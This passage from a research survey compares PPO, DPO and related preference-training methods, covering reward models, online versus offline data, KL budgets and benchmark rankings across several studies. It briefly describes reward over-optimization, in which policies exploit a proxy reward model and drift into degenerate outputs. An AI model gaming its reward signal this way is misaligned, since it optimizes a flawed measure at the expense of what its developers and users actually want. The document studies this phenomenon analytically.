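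The end-of-text token also needs careful handling. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that token, and its outputs elsewhere are almost always negative and have no clear meaning. If a summary runs out of space before it ends, the software may read one of those outputs as the reward. The team gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which also taught the model to finish in time. Developers often make a related mistake earlier, in SFT, when they also use the end-of-text token to fill empty space in a batch. The software then ignores the token during training, so the model never learns to stop.

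With these details, PPO did not need an extensive search for settings. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO at all three sizes. Their recipe included advantage normalization and a batch size of 512, which are two of the three techniques that mattered on APPS. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries of their best 6.9B model above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

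The same recipe was unreliable at 1B. Two of the runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They had higher total reward, the quantity PPO maximizes, than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries were long strings of words without spaces. A researcher who ran only one seed at this size could have concluded either that the method worked or that it failed completely.

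The reward model is a likely cause. On validation data, its agreement with human choices rose from 63% at 1B to 67% at 2.8B and 69% at 6.9B. Its agreement with GPT-3.5, the judge, rose much more, from about 40% to 73% and 77%. At 1B, the reward model disagreed with the judge more often than it agreed, so optimizing the reward could easily lower the win rate. In a 1B testbed, PPO might lose to DPO because the reward model is weak, and this problem could largely disappear at 2.8B.

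Reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, can change the measured win rate. When Huang and colleagues turned it on, the win rate fell and the summaries became shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the models with and without it performed about equally well. GPT-3.5 favored longer summaries, so whitening appeared to reduce quality when it mainly reduced length.

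Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same preference pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO's reward formula can rank two responses, but its rankings matched human choices less often than the separate reward model's did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The team suggests that a reward model can change its score easily through its final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. In this way, two methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce different results after limited training. The learning rate may not have been the best one for DPO, though, and a model that ranks responses less accurately doesn't necessarily write worse summaries.

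In the 2023 summarization test, PPO had a 57% win rate with a 6B model, well below the nearly 80% that Huang and colleagues later reported with a model of similar size. This makes it plausible that the 2023 version of PPO was weak. But the two tests used different judge models, the 80% comes from the best of several runs, and the PPO model in the later test wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, which would help it with that test's judge. Huang and colleagues also published no win rate for DPO, which might have improved just as much under the same conditions. Settling the question requires testing both methods on the same preference data with the same evaluation, as Ivison and colleagues later did.

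## Comparisons of PPO and DPO on the same preference data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained with each method on the same preference pairs, using the same tests across a broad range of skills. Neither the 2023 paper nor the earlier 2024 paper had made such a broad comparison. PPO had the higher average score with all five preference datasets, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the dataset moved the score by up to 6.3 points.

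The team started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 2. They separately varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts that PPO responds to during training. Their 11 benchmarks cover six skills, and the overall score is the average of the six skill scores, so truthfulness, with one benchmark, counts as much as instruction following, with three.

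For DPO, the team tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates in pilot runs on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models. They also searched PPO's main settings on the same data, so they tuned the two methods more evenly than Xu and colleagues did.

### The order of PPO and DPO, dataset by dataset

This table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points:

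| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers' choices) | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
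| Nectar (synthetic) | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean of the five | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO has a higher overall average than DPO in all five comparisons. Ivison and colleagues report that this lead is significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. Running that test on the five pairs of averages gives a p-value of about 0.04, just below that threshold.

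Which method scores higher on a given skill often depends on the dataset. Coding is the only skill in which PPO wins with all five datasets, and DPO scores higher on truthfulness with four of them. PPO's mean lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Across the other four datasets, DPO's safety score is 0.2 points higher on average.

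The overall winner therefore depends on which skills the team chose to test. Without the coding benchmarks, DPO would have had the higher average on StackExchange, Anthropic's data and Nectar. Without the safety benchmarks, it would have led by 0.9 points on Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback is the only dataset on which PPO stays ahead no matter which skill one removes.

Whether PPO or DPO did better at instruction following also depended on the benchmark. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, and tended to do better on the older AlpacaEval 1 as well. But its lead across the whole category was only 0.1 points, so it must have been about 3 points worse on the third benchmark, IFEval, which uses a program to check constraints such as a minimum word count.

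None of these flips is a clear rank reversal, because no skill has a large gap in both directions. For example, DPO's 8.0-point lead on truthfulness with Nectar is probably real, but PPO's 2.2-point lead with UltraFeedback could easily be noise. The table does indicate that the size of the gap depends on the data. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain some of their advantage there.

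### Better data made more difference than the algorithm

DPO models trained on 14 preference datasets had average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Three of the datasets made the model worse. Good data mostly improved truthfulness and instruction following, while factuality stayed within a point of the SFT model's score with every dataset.

Comparing that 9.5-point range with PPO's 0.7-point lead exaggerates the contrast, because the range is the gap between the best and worst of 14 options, while the lead is the average difference between two. A fairer comparison uses the five datasets that both methods used. With DPO, the average difference across all ten pairs of these datasets is 2.9 points, so the choice of dataset still mattered about four times as much as the choice of algorithm.

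A small change to the preference data can improve results as much as switching from DPO to PPO. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals PPO's mean lead over DPO.

The amount of data had a similar effect. PPO is expensive, so for the direct comparison the team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. DPO had already been through the larger versions of three of them:

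| Dataset | DPO, larger version | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |

DPO with more data beat PPO with less in all three cases. PPO might also have improved with more data, so these results don't show which algorithm is better. But a developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between DPO with more data and PPO with less, and the study did not measure how much more compute PPO needs.

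PPO and DPO ranked the five datasets in the same order, with UltraFeedback first and Chatbot Arena last. Two random orderings would match only 1 time in 120. At least in this testbed, one could have used DPO runs, which need less compute, to choose the dataset for a PPO run, though those runs would be little help in choosing between the two algorithms.

### Why a larger reward model helped less than expected

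PPO depends on its reward model, so a better one ought to increase PPO's lead over DPO. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets about four times as large. They first used each one to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, then used it in PPO.

| Reward model | Gain from picking the best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
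|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | +7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | +9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

Going from 13B to 70B on UltraFeedback raised the best-of-16 gain by 4.5 points but the PPO model's average by only 0.6. The team found this surprising and did not establish a cause, though their other results suggest possible causes.

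Part of the difference comes from how the overall average is calculated. The best-of-16 test covered only benchmarks with long written answers, while that average includes factuality, which preference training hardly changes, and safety, which was already near 92. GSM8K rose by 5 points, but this adds only about 0.4 points to the average because GSM8K is one of two reasoning benchmarks and reasoning is one of six skills.

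The training prompts probably matter too. In these runs PPO used UltraFeedback's prompts, which the smaller reward model had already been trained on. When the team switched to prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO with a 70B reward model reached 62% on the GSM8K test, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. A larger reward model seems to be most useful on unfamiliar prompts, and the main comparison had few of them.

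Picking from 16 responses is also easier for a reward model than guiding PPO. It only has to rank responses that the SFT model already writes, whereas PPO keeps changing the model in whatever direction scores well. Longer PPO training raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered GSM8K and IFEval scores, which partly offset the gain.

Adding prompts to PPO's training could also put it behind DPO. When the team repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, PPO with the 70B reward model scored 65.8 and DPO scored 64.1. (The paper's text describes DPO as better here, but its table shows PPO ahead.) Adding extra mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training lowered its score to 58.9, below even the SFT model's 61.3. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. The Llama 3 model's reasoning score alone fell by 20 points, which looks more like a failed run than a general effect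 of the prompts.

### Seventeen algorithms at one model size

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for PPO and DPO. The team, mostly at Google Research, compared 17 algorithms (the table of win rates lists 18) in more than 3,500 training runs, all on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. The tasks were Reddit summarization and Anthropic's dialogues. They then used Gemma models of two sizes to compare each algorithm's best run with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

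The table shows some of the win rates. REINFORCE is an older, simpler method related to PPO. It subtracts a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and GPO is a family of losses that includes both DPO and IPO. Best-of-N cloning imitates the best of several sampled responses.

| Algorithm | Summarization, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summarization, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
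|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| GPO | 61% | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |

DPO beats PPO by 8 to 11 points in every column. But this is online DPO, a different method from the offline DPO that Ivison and colleagues tested. The PPO search covered the learning rate, KL penalty weight and sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalization, which made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. The result is weak evidence about PPO in general, though it is good evidence about lightly tuned PPO on a very small model.

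Across all 18 rows, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.65 with the smaller judge and 0.71 with the larger one. Most of the disagreement comes from IPO, GPO and best-of-N cloning. Without them, the correlation with the smaller judge rises to 0.95. IPO ties for first place on summarization but comes 13th on dialogue, where it loses to the SFT model more often than it wins. The paper nevertheless lists IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms.

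With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so an unlucky choice of prompts can't easily explain IPO's 18-point drop, but an unlucky choice of run might. The team selected each algorithm's best run by its reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and only then measured win rates, so they could have selected a run that had learned to exploit the reward model. Some models did collapse, and one answered a Reddit post by repeating "increa" over and over. IPO's selected run on dialogue also had ten times the learning rate of its run on summarization.

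Changing the judge affected the rankings much less than changing the task did. The two judges' rankings correlate at 0.98 on summarization and almost 1 on dialogue, but both judges are Gemma models and may share biases.

There is less evidence on rewards and settings. The team also trained summarization models on a rule-based reward that combined ROUGE with a length penalty, but calculated win rates only for models trained on a learned reward. They say the two orderings roughly agree. They don't report how the order changes when the algorithms aren't at their best settings. Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate in the planned search, so a lower rate might have worked better, and the order at that rate is unknown.

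### Which differences survive equal tuning

DPO has many variants, and their inventors usually report that their version beats DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight methods, including DPO, in a common setup. They started every method from the same SFT model and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each.

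Treating the methods equally closed or greatly narrowed some very large gaps. ASFT, one of the eight, originally had no $\beta$. Adding and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summarization with a 3B model by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. The other seven methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, a spread too small to rank them reliably with 500 test summaries. ORPO originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8B model was 14.8%, far below DPO's 23.4%. With a separate SFT stage first, ORPO scored 24.1%.

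The remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A pointwise loss, such as ASFT's, pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the two scores are 5 and 3. DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.13$, and it stays the same if both scores drop by 4, to 1 and −1. ASFT's loss is $\log(1+e^{-5}) + \log(1+e^{3}) \approx 3.06$ before the drop and 0.63 after it, so shifting both scores lowers the pointwise loss even though the responses were already ranked correctly.

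Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 3B and 8B Llama models on UltraFeedback and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. At 3B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped. At 8B, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the four pointwise methods 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, none separates the 8B scores better than this one on any of the metrics. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, which is from a different model family.

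The team's explanation is that moving scores up and down uses capacity that the model could otherwise use on harder examples. On an easy task the model has spare capacity, and on a very hard one neither kind of loss achieves much, so the difference appears only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. A simpler possibility is that the 3B scores were too low to show much difference, since the best method won only 6.8% of its ArenaHard comparisons. Either way, a 3B testbed would have missed the difference of nearly 5 points between the groups at 8B.

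### When the margin is a point or two

The order within the pairwise group depends on the metric and the training setup. In an early experiment at 8B, ORPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the win rate was adjusted for length, but lost by 2.2 points on the same responses without the adjustment. ORPO also lost by 2.2 points on ArenaHard there, but won by 1.9 points in the main experiment, after the team had changed the SFT data and tuned ORPO's $\beta$. The error margins on the ArenaHard scores are between 1.6 and 2.0 points, so neither result shows that one method is better. The amount of SFT data can also change the order. ASFT was the weakest of the eight methods on ArenaHard at 8B, but with only 3% of the usual SFT examples, it overtook ORPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

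Ordinary variation between datasets could produce such flips even if PPO is better on average. On reasoning, PPO's lead over DPO in the 13B experiments averaged 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the five datasets. If the leads on other datasets were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, DPO would win on about 30% of them. For the overall score, where the mean lead was 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.5, DPO would win on about 9%. These are rough estimates because they are based on only five datasets.

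Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same 13B model and found that their ranking on reasoning changed with the preference dataset. DPO was ahead by 1.0 point with Chatbot Arena data, and PPO was ahead by 1.1 with UltraFeedback. If one team had obtained the first result with a small model and another had obtained the second with a large one, the two studies together would have suggested that PPO overtakes DPO as models grow.

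## Training on fresh responses or on a fixed dataset

PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss, their use of a reward model and the source of their training responses, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the source of the responses as far as they could by training models online and offline with the same loss. Online training did better on all four of their datasets.

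### One loss, two sources of responses

The shared loss is IPO, the fixed-gap variant of DPO. With $h_\theta$ as in the DPO loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

For any single pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises again beyond that. At the team's default of $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, so training tries to multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148. (The main text of the paper gives the target as $\beta/2$, but the appendix has the version above, which fits the team's remark that a larger $\beta$ means stronger regularization.)

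The testbed has a gold model with 11 billion parameters, which was trained on human choices and then relabeled every training pair. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabeled pairs. For online training, the same pairs were first used to train a preference model, also with 770 million parameters, to predict the better of two responses. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the preference model chose one, and the IPO loss was used to update the policy.

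Online training therefore got no extra information from the gold model, and its labels were worse because the small preference model makes mistakes. This makes online training's lead more surprising here than in most reinforcement learning outside language models, where the learner receives the true reward for each new attempt.

The team measured each policy's win rate against a fixed policy that had trained online with direct access to the gold model. The gold model judged the responses to 2,048 prompts. The team used one group of settings for online training, but for offline training they pooled results from runs with different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths. This should favor offline training, although the online settings came partly from earlier work that tuned them extensively on summarization.

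Online policies generally had a higher win rate than offline policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference was large on Reddit summarization and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and smaller on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's harmlessness data. The comparison does not account for the extra compute that online training requires.

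### Over-optimization and the KL budget

Online and offline win rates both rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the SFT model, a pattern called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used GPT-3 models at OpenAI, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters optimized a proxy's score through either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling.

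Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward followed a simple formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the reward rises at the start, and $b$ describes how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10.

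With curves of this shape, the order of two methods can depend on where one compares them. Suppose two methods both follow the PPO formula with these constants:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Reward at KL 4 | Reward at KL 25 | Peak reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.36 | 7.4 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 20.1 |

A is clearly better at a KL divergence of 4, and B is clearly better at 25. If each method is stopped at its peak, they are nearly equal. The model, data and evaluation are the same throughout, and there is no noise. A would therefore rank first in an experiment that stops early, and B would rank first in a long run.

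In the OpenAI experiments, PPO similarly needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to make the same progress, but it reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing quality, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot while adding little divergence.

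That warning also applies to the comparison between online and offline training, but less strongly. Both used the same loss, and the online policies had higher peaks. Comparing peaks doesn't depend on matching the divergence.

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization, with seven values of $\beta$ each for DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 6.9B runs with weak KL constraints mostly performed best after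 only a quarter of the training data.

The smallest model, at 1B parameters, over-optimized the most. With the same settings, it drifted much further from its starting point than the larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. At 6.9B, IPO showed little or no over-optimization.

In the same study, the ranking of two methods depended on the KL budget. The team trained the 2.8B model with standard DPO and with a length-regularized version that discourages long answers. The length-regularized version had higher win rates after a correction for length, but it did worse than standard DPO where the KL divergence was small.

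Model size seems to matter more for DPO than it did for PPO. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A likely reason for the difference is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so shrinking the policy makes the implied reward worse. With PPO, a researcher can pair a small policy with a large reward model. If this is right, a 1B testbed puts DPO at a disadvantage that would shrink at 7B. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different models, data and judges, and the PPO study had only two policy sizes.

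### Testing explanations for the online lead

Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for online training's lead. One is that it covers a wider range of responses. An online run of 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each generates 128,000 labeled pairs. The team shuffled all of these pairs and trained a new policy on them offline, so that it learned from the same responses and labels in a different order.

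On most datasets, this barely improved on ordinary offline training. With the pairs in their original order, offline training necessarily reproduces the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling lowered the win rate. So the model needs to train on responses from something close to its current version. On Chatbot Arena, however, even fully shuffled pairs gave results close to online training.

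Another possible reason is that the responses in the fixed dataset are too weak. To test this, the team used a fully trained online policy to generate both responses in every pair and the gold model to label them. Offline training on these pairs produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that generated the data. The standard theory of IPO predicts an improvement on that policy, but it assumes that the data contain every possible response, which no real dataset does.

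Tests on further datasets suggested that offline training does better when at least one response in each pair comes from the SFT model, where training starts. Pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from a late one, which gives a bigger contrast in quality, did not help. But closeness to the starting model can't be the only thing that matters, because in the 13B experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO did best with UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models.

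#### Good classifiers and poor writers

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also classify pairs of responses by picking the one with the higher $h_\theta$. If the preference model is a better classifier than the offline policy, this could explain why online training performs better.

The offline policy was a better classifier than the online one, as in the DPO comparison by Huang and colleagues. Preference models classified about 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, and offline policies peaked at around 70%. Online policies scored below 50% on the same pairs but still wrote the best responses. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that DPO and SLiC models with higher accuracy did not write better summaries.

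A policy can be good at classifying responses but poor at generating them. Suppose the SFT model gives a good response a probability of 45%, a bad one 45%, and everything else 10%, and training changes these to 5%, 0.5% and 94.5%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, because the good response is ten times as likely as the bad one, but it generates the good response only 5% of the time. In the DeepMind experiments, the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell in every kind of training, and most in offline training.

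This matters when compute is limited. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs takes almost no compute to measure, but ranking methods by it could give first place to the method whose model writes the worst responses.

#### Changing the loss and the model size

The team also replaced IPO with a much simpler loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses supplied by the model or the dataset. Online training still did better on two of three datasets. On Chatbot Arena the difference disappeared, and offline training was slightly better at high KL divergence. Training on shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. Stale data therefore seem to do less harm to imitation than to a loss that also makes rejected responses less likely.

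Finally, the team tried policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of the three datasets. On Chatbot Arena the pattern was unclear, and at 3B online and offline training differed little. On the other two datasets, the same method won in the 770M testbed and at 11B. The paper plots these results without listing the scores, so the narrowing is hard to quantify.

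It is also hard to attribute the narrowing to model size, because the larger policies trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, and the 11B model had about half a pass of SFT, compared with three to four for the 770M model. The preference model stayed at 770 million parameters, so the 11B policy was trained online with a preference model one-fourteenth of its size. The team expects a larger preference model to improve the online results and widen the gap. Developers who scale up both models may therefore see no narrowing.

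### What the theories predict about small testbeds

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the online lead through coverage. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires a limit on how much any policy could raise the probability of any response:

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

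Global coverage applies to every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response, so $C$ must be at least one over the reference model's probability for that response. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.1%, $C$ is at least 1,000. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 can raise that 0.1% to about 3.7% at most, so a constant of about 37 is enough for this response.

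Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage. The requirements differ because an online method can control the policy's KL divergence by sampling from the policy, the same practical advantage that PPO had in the three-action example.

The theory predicts that DPO will do relatively well in testbeds with few possible responses. Suppose a response consists of three words, each chosen from two equally likely options. There are 8 possible responses, and even a small dataset contains them all. With 20 such words there are 1,048,576 possible responses, and 10,000 pairs contain fewer than 2% of them. A tie between DPO and an online method in the three-word testbed would therefore be weak evidence of how they compare on the longer task. The proofs concern guarantees, though, so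 DPO can still do well without global coverage if the network generalizes sensibly from the responses in its training data.

The shuffling experiment is consistent with this theory, even though wider coverage did not help there. The shuffled dataset contains every response the online policy wrote during training, but not the responses that an offline policy might drift toward, which DPO has no check on.

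Song and colleagues also built a hybrid method, HyPO, which runs DPO on a fixed dataset and uses unlabeled samples from the current policy only to penalize its KL divergence. HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summarization, with a higher win rate and lower KL divergence, and also did better on general chat benchmarks. Some of the advantage of online training therefore seems to come from controlling drift rather than from labeling fresh responses.

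#### When checking is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why reinforcement learning with a reward model can outperform training directly on preference pairs. In principle, training directly on the pairs should be at least as good, because a reward model can't contain more information than the pairs it learned from, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. The explanation they find best supported is that on many problems it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. The reward model then only has to learn a simple rule, and reinforcement learning limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule.

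Factoring a number illustrates the difference between checking an answer and finding one. Checking that 4,717 is 53 × 89 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors by trying the primes in order takes 16 divisions. A model could learn to check such answers from far fewer examples than it would need to learn to find them.

On this account, online training should have little advantage when checking a response is about as hard as writing one. This may be nearly true of film-review sentiment, where DPO won in 2023, since a model that recognizes a cheerful sentence can probably write one. By the same reasoning, online training should have a larger lead on mathematics and programming. But PPO's lead on programming problems in 2024 is not a clean test of this, because running each new program gave PPO true information that was not in any preference dataset.

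#### When one of the models is too small

Both of these theories favor online training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives a more balanced result, in which either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model can do better, depending on how the models are misspecified. A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters fits the truth, which is a reasonable concern in a small testbed.

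A small case shows how such a split can arise. There are three equally common prompts and two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely under the reference model. A's true reward is 6 higher than B's on the first prompt and 2 lower on each of the others. Set $\beta = 1$ and assume unlimited data and perfect training. The table gives the probability of choosing A when one of the models is too small to tell the prompts apart:

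| Model that can't tell the prompts apart | Reward model plus PPO | DPO | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 66% on every prompt | 41% on every prompt | PPO |
| The reward model | 41% on every prompt | 99.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% | DPO |
| Neither | 99.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% | 99.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% | Equal |

If the policy is too small, it has to make one choice for all three prompts. PPO correctly favors A, because A's reward is higher by 0.67 on average. DPO favors B, because it fits how often A wins, which is only 41% of the time. If the reward model is too small instead, it learns that 41% win rate and PPO wrongly favors B, while DPO learns the right preference for each prompt.

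Which method does better therefore depends on whether the policy or the reward model is the bottleneck. PPO has the advantage in a testbed with a small policy and a large, accurate reward model, and DPO has it when the reward model is weak. Scaling up only one of these models could reverse the result. The theory's experiments used only small language models, so they don't show how large these effects are in production-scale training.

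### How fresh the responses need to be

Online and offline training are the two ends of a range. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested points in between with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. One copy of the model generates responses and another trains on them. The generating copy receives the trained weights every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the generating copy never changes. The team calls everything in between semi-online.

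They trained separate models on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, and on real user requests, where a reward model scores the responses. Language models judged the results on the requests. All scores are percentages, and higher is better:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4 judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
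|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

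(The headings above the last four columns in the paper appear to be in the wrong order. The order here follows the error ranges and a second table in the paper.)

Semi-online training closes most of the gap between offline and online DPO. On mathematics, training on responses up to 100 updates old gave all of the online gain on MATH500 and about 90% of it on NuminaMath. On user requests, $s = 10$ gave 93% to 97% of the gain in three of the four comparisons, but only 39% on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as judge. This fits the DeepMind finding that light shuffling does no harm.

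The offline data in this study came from the starting model, so the offline deficit can't come from using another model's responses. It probably arose because the data grew stale as the policy changed. Data can become too stale to train on. On user requests, the team found $s = 100$ too unstable to use with their settings, and 100 updates there are about three passes over the 1,000 training prompts.

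The ranking of online DPO and GRPO depends on the judge. On ArenaHard, online DPO led by 5.1 points with GPT-4 as the judge, and GRPO led by 3.9 with GPT-4o. Both gaps are more than three times their standard errors, so judging noise is unlikely to explain them. But each result comes from a single 8B model, and the reported errors don't include variation between training runs. The differences of a point or two between semi-online and online DPO are not meaningful.

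Online DPO on user requests alone improved results on those requests but reduced the model's MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The chat benchmarks don't measure this drop, and a testbed that evaluates only the skill it trains would also miss it.

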